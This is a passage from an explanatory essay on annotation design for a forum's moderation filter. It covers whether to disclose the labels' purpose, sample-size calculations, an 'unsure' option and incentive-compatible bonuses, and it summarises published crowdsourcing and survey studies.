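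The researchers could measure accuracy only for people who labelled something. More people dropped out of the group whose work was to be discarded, and the researchers presume that dropouts would have done worse work, so the true harm to accuracy may be larger than measured.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from purpose. The cancer research video also thanked workers, and they heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" 16 times before they began. The workers who were told their labels would be discarded had no purpose, but also no reason to expect anyone to check their clicks. Chandler and Kapelner point to this missing incentive. In a survey afterwards, these workers did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers given no explanation did, so the message may have made them careless without making the task feel pointless.

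The cells were deliberately easy to recognise, so a purpose statement could do little to clarify the task. The experiment therefore isolates the effect on effort fairly well, but this limits what the forum can learn from it. More effort would help an annotator who skims a long comment and misses the insult in its last line, but it would do much less to resolve a disagreement between two careful annotators about whether "Typical of people from that part of town" is demeaning.

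More output is not always good for a labelling project, either. If people who like the purpose stay and label hundreds of comments while others leave after ten, the dataset mostly reflects the views of those who stayed. The moderators can avoid this by capping how many comments each annotator labels.

They should also avoid using a worthy purpose to save on wages. Workers in the cancer research group earned less per hour because they kept working as the pay per image fell, and Chandler and Kapelner present the chance to get people to work for less as a finding that would interest employers. Workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues said they would need an average of $13.72 an hour to accept a task, about ten times what the cancer research group earned.

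### Steering towards an outcome

The main experiments on steering use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Someone interested only in money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 proposals for dividing $10. The participants' share ranged from $1 to $6, and they believed that half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of the participant's earnings from it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

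In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, when the bonus would be three times as large. They saw a reminder in every round, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". Another 103 people played the same game with no mention of training. The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the second group, but both groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 at similar rates. The test statistics imply a modest effect on unfair offers, about a third of a standard deviation.

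Those people might just have wanted to face a more generous opponent later. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 127 people trained an AI that they would meet themselves, 107 trained one that only other people would meet, and 101 did no training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. They also accepted fewer fair offers, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4. Whether the offer came from an AI or a person made little difference in either experiment.

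*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same change in behaviour across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers also invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time continued to reject more unfair offers. The researchers call this a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, this is a problem for a labelling project, because a purpose statement may still influence annotators in later batches that do not include it.

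It is less clear that people were deliberately shaping the AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by Treiman, Ho and Kool, participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals instead of making them. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them later, but they rejected the unfair offers anyway. The researchers interpret this as people relying more on intuition than calculation. Kool had similarly told WashU that participants in the 2024 experiments "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

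If so, "steering" may describe the result better than the motive. Reminding people that an AI is learning from them may bring a norm to mind, which they then follow without working out how their labels will affect the AI. On the forum, the norm might be to protect people from abuse or to let them speak freely, and annotators could shift towards either one.

Other experiments suggest that people do not always respond to how an algorithm will affect others. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022), by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 161 people each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with a passive partner. All of them knew that an algorithm would learn from these choices and make one more, which would count toward both players' pay. Some also knew that their choices would train an algorithm to decide for a future pair of strangers,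 but this knowledge alone did not make them less selfish. They chose more fairly only when they would receive a share of the future pair's earnings and had a 50% chance of getting the passive partner's share instead of their own.

That result is compatible with the ultimatum game experiments, because even the comparison group in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment knew that it was training an algorithm. The experiment also had only 30 to 34 decision-makers per group, too few to detect a small effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people change their answers whenever strangers stand to gain or lose.

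The number of people training the system may matter too. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) found that people chose more selfishly when their decisions had less influence on the algorithm, which the researchers attribute to diffusion of responsibility. If a forum has a hundred annotators and the moderators combine each annotator's answers with those of four others, one annotator has very little influence. She may therefore feel less pressure to steer the filter, or less responsibility for labelling carefully.

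Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the ultimatum game experiments as evidence that annotators change their annotations when they believe a system will learn from them. The participants were players, however, and a game differs from labelling in ways that make it hard to predict the size or even the direction of any effect:

- A player who rejects $3 is not giving a wrong answer, since the game asks only what she wants to do. An annotator has a rule to apply and can recognise that she is departing from it.
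- Rejecting an offer costs the player money. Passing a rule-breaking comment costs an annotator nothing unless the moderators check her work, so steering could be more common in labelling than in the game.
- Most players share a preference for fairer offers, so their changes add up. Annotators may want opposite things from a filter. If half of them flag 20% of comments instead of 30% and the other half flag 40%, the average is still 30%, and the only sign of steering is more disagreement.

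People who know what a study is about do not necessarily behave differently because of it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson (2019), with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the researchers' hypothesis did not change the results. The result may not apply to purpose statements, though, because these may concern something people care about themselves, whereas a hypothesis gives them a chance to please the researcher. The forum would learn more from a direct test on its own comments.

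### Disclosing or withholding the purpose

The argument against telling annotators what the labels will be used for is that it could shift all their labels in the same direction. If the words "removes comments" make everyone more lenient, for example, going from ten annotators to a thousand would reduce random error but leave the average just as lenient.

But if moderators don't say what the labels are for, annotators can still guess. One worker in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment who had received no explanation wrote, "I assumed the 'objects' were cells". The forum's annotators will probably guess too, and their guesses may differ. One might imagine a filter that deletes comments, another a university study, and a third a warning beside the comment. Their labels would then differ partly because they had answered different questions.

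For a rule question, the label's use may also be part of what the moderators need people to judge. A comment can be bad enough for a warning but not for a ban. If the moderators want to know whether people would support removing a comment, they have to mention removal, and an annotator who becomes more careful after reading about it gives them a better answer. If the moderators only want to know whether the comment contains an insult, the same change would be an error.

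Annotators also have their own interest in knowing the purpose, whatever its effect on label quality. Someone might gladly outline buildings in aerial photographs for a flood map but refuse to outline the same buildings for a weapons system. She can't make that choice if the instructions mention only buildings. The risk of steering her labels is a weak reason to deny her the choice, since the project would be withholding the purpose precisely because she might object to it.

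Workers also need to know what kind of content they will see. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 23.7% said offensive content would make them decide not to complete a task, and 20.4% admitted to answering questions about it untruthfully. When asked what information they would most like before sensitive tasks, 43.4% chose a general content warning, 30.9% a specific one such as "homophobia", and 23.7% mental health resources. Huang and colleagues recommend giving both kinds of warning and explaining the purpose of the questions and how the data will be used.

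Inventing a purpose is worse than withholding one. Chandler and Kapelner needed deception to observe ordinary working behaviour. Their "cancer research" group labelled composite images, made by pasting the same clusters of cells onto different backgrounds. Another group believed its labels were being discarded, but they were used as data on accuracy. The forum has no comparable scientific reason to mislead people. Chandler and Kapelner expect an ethics board to require a debriefing, and they advise other researchers to wait until data collection ends, because workers talk to one another. A debriefing comes too late for anyone who would have refused the job had they known the truth.

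On balance, the moderators should tell annotators who wants the labels, what kind of material they will see, what the system will do with a flagged comment and what might happen to its author. They should leave out any hint of the result they hope for. A statement could read: "This forum will use your labels to train a filter. It will hide comments that break the rule, and authors can appeal to a moderator. Please apply the rule as written, even if you think it is too strict or too lenient." By contrast, "Help us rid the forum of hate" implies that a good annotator flags a lot.

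What annotators were told about the labels' use can become false later. If the moderators collect labels for a filter that hides comments and then use them to ban people automatically, the annotators agreed to something else, and they may have required less evidence than a ban should. The moderators should then collect some new labels from annotators who have been told about the new use, and check whether they match the old ones.

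### Testing a purpose statement

The moderators can measure the effect of their statement with a randomised test. Half the annotators get instructions that fully describe what the filter does and what happens to authors. The other half get the same instructions with only a broad description, such as "These labels will help a forum develop moderation software." Both groups see the content warning and learn who is asking for the labels. After the test, the moderators give everyone the full description and let people withdraw their labels if they object.

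Each annotator should see only one version. Showing both to the same person would be cheaper, but the 2024 ultimatum game experiments suggest that someone who has read the full description might not go back to answering as they did before.

Suppose annotators flag 25% of comments with the broad description, and the moderators want to detect a rise to 30%. They use the usual 5% significance cut-off and want 80% power, meaning that if the true rates are 25% and 30%, the test should find a significant difference four times out of five. In the standard formula, these choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

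labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 − 0.25)²

= 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

This assumes that every label is independent, as if 1,250 different people had each labelled one comment. In practice, one annotator labels many comments, and a strict annotator is strict about most of them. Her fiftieth label therefore adds less information than the first label from someone new. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between annotators. If it is 0.05 and each person labels 50 comments, the moderators need to multiply the number of labels by:

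1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

That makes about 4,300 labels from 86 annotators in each group, or about 8,600 labels from 172 annotators in total. With 860 comments, the moderators could collect five labels per comment in each group. They should give both groups the same sets of 50 comments, so that neither gets nastier comments by chance.

The balance between people and labels depends on how many comments each person sees:

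| Comments per annotator | Multiplier | Labels per group | Annotators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 1,800 | 181 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 4,300 | 86 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 13,700 | 68 |

Having each person label 200 comments instead of 50 more than triples the total number of labels but reduces each group by only 18 people. The moderators need at least about 63 annotators per group, however many comments each person labels. The 0.05 is only an assumption, so they should estimate the value from a pilot. If it is 0.10, the multiplier for 50 comments rises to 5.9 and the test needs about 148 annotators per group.

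A moderator who overlooked this might recruit 25 people per group, collect 50 labels from each and assume that 1,250 labels per group were enough. The test would detect the difference only about 33% of the time. If the moderator also analysed the labels as though they were independent, they would find a significant difference about 29% of the time even when the statement had no effect. The analysis should compare annotators' individual flag rates or use a statistical model that accounts for who gave each label.

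People leaving the task can also create a false effect. Suppose half the annotators are strict and flag 40% of comments, and half are lenient and flag 20%, so the overall rate is 30%. If the full description makes a fifth of the lenient annotators quit, the rate rises to about 31%, although nobody has changed an answer. Annotators must be free to leave, so the moderators should record how many leave each group and when. They should also fix the number of comments per person, since knowing the purpose can lead people to label more.

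A difference in flag rates does not show which group labelled better. To investigate that, the moderators can include some comments that are plainly harmless and some that plainly break the rule, and can agree on their own careful verdicts for a sample of the doubtful ones. The possible effects should then leave different traces:

| What the full description does | Doubtful comments | Clear comments | Agreement between annotators |
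|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the question | Labels move closer to the moderators' verdicts | Little change | Rises |
| Increases effort | Little change | Fewer mistakes | Rises slightly |
| Raises the decision threshold | Fewer flags | Little change | Could rise or fall |
| Gives people an outcome to steer towards | More or fewer flags | More mistakes, mostly in one direction | Falls if people want different outcomes |

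These are predictions, and a statement may have several effects at once. Agreement and mistakes on clear comments also need separate sample size calculations, because 86 annotators per group may be too few to detect small changes in them.

At the end, the moderators should ask everyone what they thought the labels were for, as *Can Humans Detect AI?* asked its participants to guess what the study was about. If most people with the broad description had already assumed that a filter would delete flagged comments, a null result would mean only that people learned nothing new from the full description. If the full description moves labels away from the moderators' verdicts, the moderators should check it for wording that suggests a preferred answer and test a more neutral version.

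## Deciding whether to offer an unsure option

So far, the forum's annotators have had to flag or pass every comment, even when they don't know which is right. The moderators could add a third answer, "unsure". Annotators would then guess less often, but some comments would have no label.

### What an unsure answer can mean

An annotator might press "unsure" for at least five reasons:

| Reason | Example on the forum | What would help |
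|---|---|---|
| She lacks knowledge | The comment uses a nickname she has never heard | Asking someone who knows it |
| The comment is ambiguous | "Typical of people from that part of town" could be about contempt or parking | Showing the conversation, if it settles the matter |
| The instructions are unclear | They do not say whether insulting an argument counts | Rewriting the instructions |
| No label fits | The author has deleted the text and only a blank post remains | Adding a label |
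| She wants to save effort | The comment is six paragraphs long | Checking her work |

A single unsure button records all five the same way. If the moderators send every unsure comment to another annotator, that will help with the nickname, but the next annotator won't know whether insults to arguments count either.

One solution is to review the unsure items afterwards. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), annotators inspected all 400,000 documents in a collection that researchers use to test document classifiers. They judged whether each document met the criteria for its category, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead then reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer, partly to find criteria that needed revising. The audit distinguishes documents that fit no category, fit several, or belong in a different category. It keeps "unsure" for cases that the review could not settle.

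Another solution is to give annotators separate answers for different reasons for being unsure from the start. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checking claims against a set of articles could choose "Conflicting Evidence with No Clear Resolution" or "I Don't Understand the Claim". The researchers treated the first answer as a finding that the evidence was inconclusive and excluded the second from their analysis. Each made up only 1.6% of the labels, but the four annotators had all passed a screening test, and a less selected group might have used these answers more.

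*No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) lets annotators answer "can't solve" for an image, and its statistical model treats that answer separately from the proper categories. However, the model doesn't account for differences between annotators, so if someone presses "can't solve" to finish faster, that answer still counts as evidence that the image is unsolvable.

Some evidence suggests that unsure answers reflect ambiguous items. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people labelled images of handwritten digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14% of an image's annotators were unsure about at least one digit when the image came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwriting, compared with 42% when it was an artificial blend of two digits.

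Small neural networks also tended to be less confident about the MNIST images that made more people unsure. For networks trained on soft labels that included the unsure answers, the correlation was between −0.62 and −0.71, but this is partly circular because those labels already reflected people's doubts. For networks trained only on the majority label, the correlation was weaker but still clear, between −0.34 and −0.47. Pavlovic and colleagues caution against extending their results to language, and a blurred digit is a much simpler kind of ambiguity than a remark that may or may not be contemptuous.

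### How confident an annotator should be

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1 and an unsure answer costs d. Let c be an annotator's confidence, meaning the probability that the label she thinks more likely is correct. Her expected costs are:

cost of answering = 1 − c

cost of pressing "unsure" = d

She should therefore answer if c is at least 1 − d. If a moderator's review of an unsure comment costs 40 cents and a wrong label does about $2 of harm, d is 0.40 / 2 = 0.2, and she should answer only when she is at least 80% confident. With two labels, she can always choose one she is at least 50% confident in, so she should never press the button if d is more than 0.5.

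Applied to the four comments from earlier, with the same made-up probabilities, the rule gives:

| Comment | Probability that it breaks the rule | Confidence in the likelier label | d = 0.2 | d = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that fixed my printer" | 0.01 | 0.99 | Pass | Pass |
| "That's a stupid argument" | 0.40 | 0.60 | Unsure | Pass |
| "Typical of people from that part of town" | 0.60 | 0.60 | Unsure | Flag |
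| "People like her are worthless" | 0.97 | 0.97 | Flag | Flag |

This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the penalty is instead 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, and still 0.2 for an unsure answer, flagging is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × 3 is at most 0.2, so p has to be at least 0.93. Passing is worthwhile only when p is at most 0.2. Unsure is the best answer for any p between those values, whereas a forced choice with the same penalties has a single threshold at 0.75.

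The rule depends on annotators knowing how likely they are to be right. According to the research reviewed in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025), annotators' confidence is usually reliable, but unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves. These are the annotators whose guesses the moderators most want to avoid. Annotators also differ in how much doubt they tolerate before they press the unsure button. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method of combining answers ignores these differences.

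### Fewer wrong labels

Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015), in *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option*, tested an unsure option in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which items to have labelled next so that it learns as much as possible from each. With several annotators, it must also choose whom to ask.

Their first experiment used ten simulated annotators, each with an area of expertise covering about a fifth of the items. Inside that area, an annotator chose the correct one of two labels 90 to 100% of the time. Outside it, the annotator was right 50 to 60% of the time when forced to choose a label, and always answered "unsure" when that option was available.

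These assumptions nearly guarantee fewer wrong labels. Taking the midpoints of the ranges, 100 requests sent to random annotators would bring:

| | Right labels | Wrong labels | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Unsure option | 19 | 1 | 80 |

The algorithms in the experiment did not choose annotators at random, but they also received far fewer wrong labels when annotators could answer "unsure". The most accurate classifier came from a new algorithm that used the unsure answers to learn which annotators to ask about which items. However, the experiment simulated annotators who knew exactly where their expertise ended, and real people often don't know this.

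The researchers also had five people from their university label 1,000 tweets by topic. The annotators could choose one of four topics or "I'm unsure", and the tweets' hashtags served as the answer key.

| Annotator | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 22 | 398 | 96% |
| 2 | 732 | 33 | 235 | 96% |
| 3 | 660 | 73 | 267 | 90% |
| 4 | 425 | 89 | 486 | 83% |
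| 5 | 741 | 47 | 212 | 94% |

Overall, the annotators were unsure 32% of the time. Zhong and colleagues infer that many poor labels would have entered the data without the option. That is plausible, but nobody in this part of the study had to choose a topic, so we don't know how good the guesses would have been. An annotator who had narrowed a tweet down to two topics and then guessed would have been right about half the time.

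Annotator 4 pressed "unsure" more often than anyone else and made the most mistakes, so frequent use of the button doesn't guarantee that a person's other labels are good. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that falsely confident annotators could make their algorithm perform worse, and they suggest separately estimating how often each person is right.

### When the option saves money

An unsure answer takes up an annotator's time without producing a label. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, asked when offering the option still makes it cheaper to get a correct majority vote. In their model, annotators are paid the same for every answer, including "unsure", because they would guess if "unsure" earned them nothing.

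They derive how many answers are enough to make the majority vote correct with high probability. The main terms are:

without the option: 1 / (2μ − 1)²

with the option: 1 / ((2T − 1)² × η)

Here μ is the average annotator's probability of being right, T is the minimum ability required to answer, and η is the share of annotators who meet it. The quantity 2μ − 1 is 0 for a group that does no better than chance and 1 for a group that is always right. Raising T improves the labels but reduces η, so more of the money goes to unsure answers.

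Take two invented groups of annotators. In the first, 20% are right three quarters of the time and the other 80% are guessing. In the second, half are right 85% of the time and half are right 75% of the time. The forum pays 5 cents per answer and wants the majority vote on a comment to be right 95% of the time. With the option, only the better annotators in each group answer. Calculating the votes directly gives these budgets for one comment:

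| | Mostly guessing | All fairly good |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (μ) | 55% | 80% |
| Answers needed without the option | About 270 | 7 |
| Cost without the option | $13.50 | $0.35 |
| Labels needed with the option | 9 | 5 |
| Answers paid for with the option, on average | 45 | 10 |
| Cost with the option | $2.25 | $0.50 |

In the first group, the forum pays for 36 unsure answers to get nine labels and still saves more than 80%. In the second, the option raises the cost by over 40% because it discards usable answers. Ding and Zhou's main terms change in the same directions, falling from 100 to 20 for the first group and rising from 2.8 to 4.1 for the second.

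The savings therefore require abilities to vary a lot and the threshold to be above the average ability. Annotators must also be honest, and the more confident ones must tend to be more able. To exclude some of the weakest annotators, Ding and Zhou first give everyone a short test on gold items, whose answers the project already knows. In their simulations, the option reduced the number of annotators needed even with a single test question, and the reduction was larger when abilities varied more. However, the simulated annotators averaged only 52% accuracy before the test, so filtering them could help a lot. The paper has no experiment with people.

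The model also assumes that every item is equally difficult. Under that assumption, an unsure answer depends only on the annotator, and the project can always find someone else who knows. Asking someone else would work for the unfamiliar nickname on the forum. But if nearly everyone is unsure about "Typical of people from that part of town", paying more people would mostly produce more unsure answers.

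### Surveys and the temptation to save effort

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. One worry is that the option makes it easy to satisfice, which means to settle for a good-enough answer instead of thinking the question through.

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys from around 1990 that gave only some people an explicit no-opinion option. People chose the option more often later in the survey, and it appealed most to those with less education and those who put little effort into answering. Offering it did not make the remaining answers more consistent when the researchers asked again, as it should have if it had mainly removed people who would otherwise make up an opinion. The surveys had therefore lost answers without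 gaining quality. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this advice online by randomly assigning 4,810 Americans on Prolific to answer eight questions about political issues with or without a "don't know" option. Both groups could skip questions. The group without the option skipped 10 times out of 19,240, while the group with it skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15%. "Don't know" answers ranged from roughly 6% on the easier issues to 38.5% on the estate tax.

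The option made little difference to the overall balance of opinion. Among people who took a side, it moved the result an average of one percentage point away from an even split, which could easily be chance. This agrees with Krosnick and colleagues. But the option made more difference among people who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. Without it, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, as they would if many of them were guessing. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Three of the eight issues did not show the expected shift in this group, and some of the shifts on the others were not statistically significant, so the evidence for guessing is only suggestive.

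Less informed people also chose "don't know" about twice as often as well-informed people. An unsure option on the forum could likewise change whose judgements end up in the data. If younger annotators recognise more slang, they may supply most of the labels on comments that contain it.

How far these results apply to labelling is unclear. Someone answering an attitude question may be able to work out an opinion with effort, but an annotator can't work out what an unfamiliar nickname means just by trying harder. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Luskin and Bullock (2011), who found that "don't know" answers to factual survey questions mostly indicated a lack of knowledge. Applying a written rule to a comment is closer to answering a factual question in this respect. The attitude research applies more directly if the forum instead asks, "Do you personally find this comment demeaning?"

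Annotators may have a stronger reason to satisfice than survey respondents do. They often label hundreds of items for a fixed payment per item, so answering faster raises their hourly pay. Leaving out the unsure option does not solve this, because a careless annotator can press "does not break the rule" just as fast. That answer is worse than a careless "unsure" because it looks like a considered judgment.

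In some tasks, annotators rarely choose the unsure option. Beck reports that annotators in the 2022 hate speech experiment chose "don't know" about 2% of the time, and he considers the option's value in labelling unclear. The rates in *VeriTrail* were similarly low, but the five people who sorted tweets by topic were unsure about nearly a third of them.

A direct test would randomly give the option to some annotators and withhold it from others. Such experiments are hard to find in labelling, even in recent work. Pavlovic and colleagues state that an unsure option does not encourage satisficing, citing a 2024 position paper by Eckman, Plank and Kreuter. But all their annotators had the option, and they excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks, the people most likely to have used the option to save effort.

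The moderators could run the test themselves by giving half the annotators two answers to choose from and the other half three. Anyone who pressed "unsure" would later see the same comment again with only the two original answers. The moderators would then compare these second answers with their own careful verdicts. If the forum has set d at 0.2, annotators should press "unsure" only when they are less than 80% confident, so their second answers should be right less than 80% of the time. If the figure is 60%, the option is mostly removing poor labels. If it is 90%, annotators are being too cautious or avoiding work, and the forum is losing usable labels.

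### Dropping the unclear comments

Even if every annotator uses the option honestly, it can still distort the dataset. Suppose the forum has 100 comments, of which 35 break the rule:

| | Clear comments | Unclear comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Break the rule | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Share that break the rule | 25% | 75% | 35% |

Annotators mark all 20 unclear comments as unsure, and the moderators drop them. Even if every remaining label is correct, the measured rate of rule-breaking is now 20 out of 80, or 25%. More annotators would not fix this, because the missing comments differ from the ones that remain. The size of the error is:

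true rate − measured rate = share dropped × (rate among dropped comments − rate among kept comments)

= 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10

Dropping unclear comments would cause no error in the estimated rate if they broke the rule as often as clear ones, and would make the estimate too high if they broke it less often. The error can't be larger than the share of comments dropped, so dropping 2% could shift the rate by at most two percentage points, but dropping a third could shift it by up to 33.

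The labels would meanwhile look better than before. Say that annotators are right about 95% of the clear comments and, when they have to choose, 60% of the unclear ones:

| | Accuracy | Measured rate of rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear comments dropped | 95% | 27.5% |
| Forced choice | 88% | 33% |
| Forced choice, annotators pass every unclear comment | 81% | 22% |

In the second row, the forced choice produces worse labels but a better estimate of the rate, because some false alarms and misses cancel out. But if annotators give every unclear comment the benefit of the doubt, as in the third row, the estimate is worse than if the moderators had dropped those comments.

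A classifier's test score can mislead in the same way. If a classifier is right about 95% of clear comments and 60% of unclear ones, it will score 95% on a test set without the unclear comments but only 88% on the forum, where 20% of comments are unclear. Training it without them also leaves it with no examples of the comments it is most likely to get wrong.

The moderators should therefore keep the unsure comments in the dataset and report how many there are. In the example, readers who know that 20 of the 100 comments are unresolved can work out that the true rate is between 20% and 40%, if the other labels are correct. The moderators can narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of the unresolved comments.

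### Offering the option and wording it

An unsure option makes most sense when a wrong label is much worse than a missing one and someone is available to review the unsure items. Labelling fractures on X-rays is an example, if a senior radiologist can check the doubtful images. The option is also useful when annotators know very different things, and in a pilot, where moderators can use unsure answers to find gaps in the instructions.

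A forced choice is better when the forum wants to estimate how common rule-breaking is and can't review the unsure comments. It also works well when the annotators are all fairly good, or when each comment gets many answers, since a 6 to 4 split already shows that the comment is doubtful. After each annotator chooses, the moderators can still ask how confident she is.

For the forum's training data, a reasonable compromise is to offer the unsure option and then ask annotators who choose it for their best guess. The moderators can send the comment for review and still have an answer to fall back on. They should store the guess separately from ordinary labels, since the annotator has said she is unsure of it.

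The option should be a visible button beside the two labels. Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents almost never skipped a question, even though they knew that they could. The button could read "I can't decide", and pressing it could open a short list of reasons:

- "I don't know a word, name or reference in this comment."
- "The comment could reasonably mean two different things."
- "The instructions don't say how to treat a comment like this."
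- "Neither answer fits this comment."

These reasons cover four of the five meanings. The fifth is saving effort, which few people would admit to, so the moderators have to look for it in other ways, such as checking who presses the button within two seconds or uses it on plainly harmless comments. The extra click also makes "I can't decide" slightly slower than a label, and so somewhat less tempting. If the list of reasons were long, annotators might guess a label to avoid it.

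The instructions should also give the confidence threshold in everyday terms, such as "Choose 'I can't decide' if you think you would be wrong more than one time in five." Otherwise, one annotator may press the button at the slightest doubt and another only when she is completely lost. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately gave no examples of when to be unsure, because annotators might copy them. That was sensible for studying how people naturally express doubt, but the forum wants its annotators to use the button consistently. It should therefore include one or two examples and check in the pilot that annotators also use the button for comments unlike those examples.

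## Paying for, counting and training on unsure answers

Annotators who earn nothing for "unsure" have a reason to guess, so Ding and Zhou's model uses the same payment for every answer. But, as they also warn, if the forum pays 5 cents for either a label or "unsure", an annotator makes the most money by choosing "unsure" for every comment without reading it. The moderators need a payment that makes "unsure" the better choice only when the annotator is unsure.

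### A bonus that multiplies

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, solve this with a bonus based on gold items, which the moderators hide among the other comments in each batch. The moderators also choose a confidence threshold, T. The bonus starts at a set amount and changes with each gold item:

- A correct label multiplies it by 1/T.
- "Unsure" leaves it unchanged.
- A wrong label reduces it to zero.

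If an annotator thinks her label has probability c of being correct, giving it multiplies her bonus on average by:

c × 1/T + (1 − c) × 0 = c/T

Answering "unsure" multiplies the bonus by 1, so labelling pays more only when c is greater than T. Because the final bonus is a product, the same comparison applies to each gold item separately, as long as her chances of being right on different items are independent. Any comment could be gold, so she should make this comparison for every comment.

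With the forum's threshold of 0.8, three gold items and a maximum bonus of one dollar, the bonus starts at 51.2 cents (0.8³ dollars), and each correct label multiplies it by 1.25.

| Answers to the three gold items | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three correct | $1.00 |
| Two correct, one unsure | 80 cents |
| One correct, two unsure | 64 cents |
| Three unsure | 51.2 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

Say an annotator has labelled two gold items correctly and has 80 cents when she reaches the third. If she is 60% confident, labelling it would leave her with 60 cents on average, so she should press "unsure" and keep the 80. If she is 90% confident, labelling it would leave her with 90 cents on average, so she should do it.

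Adding up rewards would also encourage honesty. The forum could divide the dollar equally among the gold items and pay a full share for a correct label, 80% of a share for "unsure" and nothing for an error. The multiplying bonus is better at limiting what the forum pays to people who contribute nothing. These are the average bonuses for three kinds of annotator:

| Annotator | Multiplying, 3 gold items | Multiplying, 10 gold items | Adding, any number |
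|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything, right 95% of the time | 86 cents | 60 cents | 95 cents |
| Always presses "unsure" | 51 cents | 11 cents | 80 cents |
| Guesses between the two labels | 12.5 cents | 0.1 cents | 50 cents |

With three gold items, someone who never reads a comment still gets half the maximum. Ten gold items largely fix that, but the careful annotator in the first row then loses her whole bonus 40% of the time, up from 14%.

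### Why one error costs everything

Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that makes annotators label an item exactly when their confidence exceeds T and also satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch". Under this condition, someone who labels at least one gold item and gets all of those labels wrong must receive no bonus. Although this is much milder than cancelling the bonus after a single error, the two requirements together make that cancellation necessary.

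An annotator whose confidence is exactly T must earn the same on average whether she labels the item or not. Otherwise, she would switch at some other level of confidence. This means that:

T × bonus if right + (1 − T) × bonus if wrong = bonus if unsure

If an annotator labels one gold item wrongly and presses "unsure" on the rest, her bonus is zero by the no-free-lunch condition. If she considers labelling one of the unsure items instead, that zero is the right-hand side of the equation. The left-hand side contains her bonuses for labelling the item correctly and wrongly, and since bonuses can't be negative, both must be zero. Repeating this step shows that any set of answers with an error must earn nothing.

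They also prove that no other rule with the right threshold pays less to people who guess. However, the forum must still pay something to annotators who answer "unsure" every time, because otherwise someone who really was unsure about every comment would do better to guess.

The proofs assume that every item has one correct answer, that annotators know how confident they are, and that they try to earn as much as possible on average.

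### Tests of the bonus

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, naming dog breeds and transcribing blurry text. One group had no unsure option and earned a fixed amount for each correct gold item. A second group had the option and the multiplying bonus, and a third could also state how sure they were. Each group had 35 workers per task, for a total of 945 completed tasks.

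Workers with the option made far fewer errors on the items they attempted, and the average payment was usually similar or lower. For the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers. The multiplying bonus reduced the number of wrong majority labels in most cases, often by half or more, even though some votes were missing.

The groups differed in both their answer options and their pay, so the experiment can't show how much the bonus contributed. The thresholds ranged from 0.33 to 0.67, well below the forum's 0.8. Shah and Zhou doubt that workers fully understood the rule after one short task, and they don't think moderately different payments would have changed the results much.

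*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) provides some evidence about the effect of pay alone. It compared two groups of workers who could both tick several possible answers to a question. One group received a fixed bonus, while the other group's bonus shrank with each wrong answer they ticked and fell to zero if they missed the correct one. The groups answered differently in all three tasks (p < 0.01). The test treated all responses as independent although each worker gave many, so it probably overstates the evidence. It also doesn't show which group gave more useful answers.

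### Objections to the bonus

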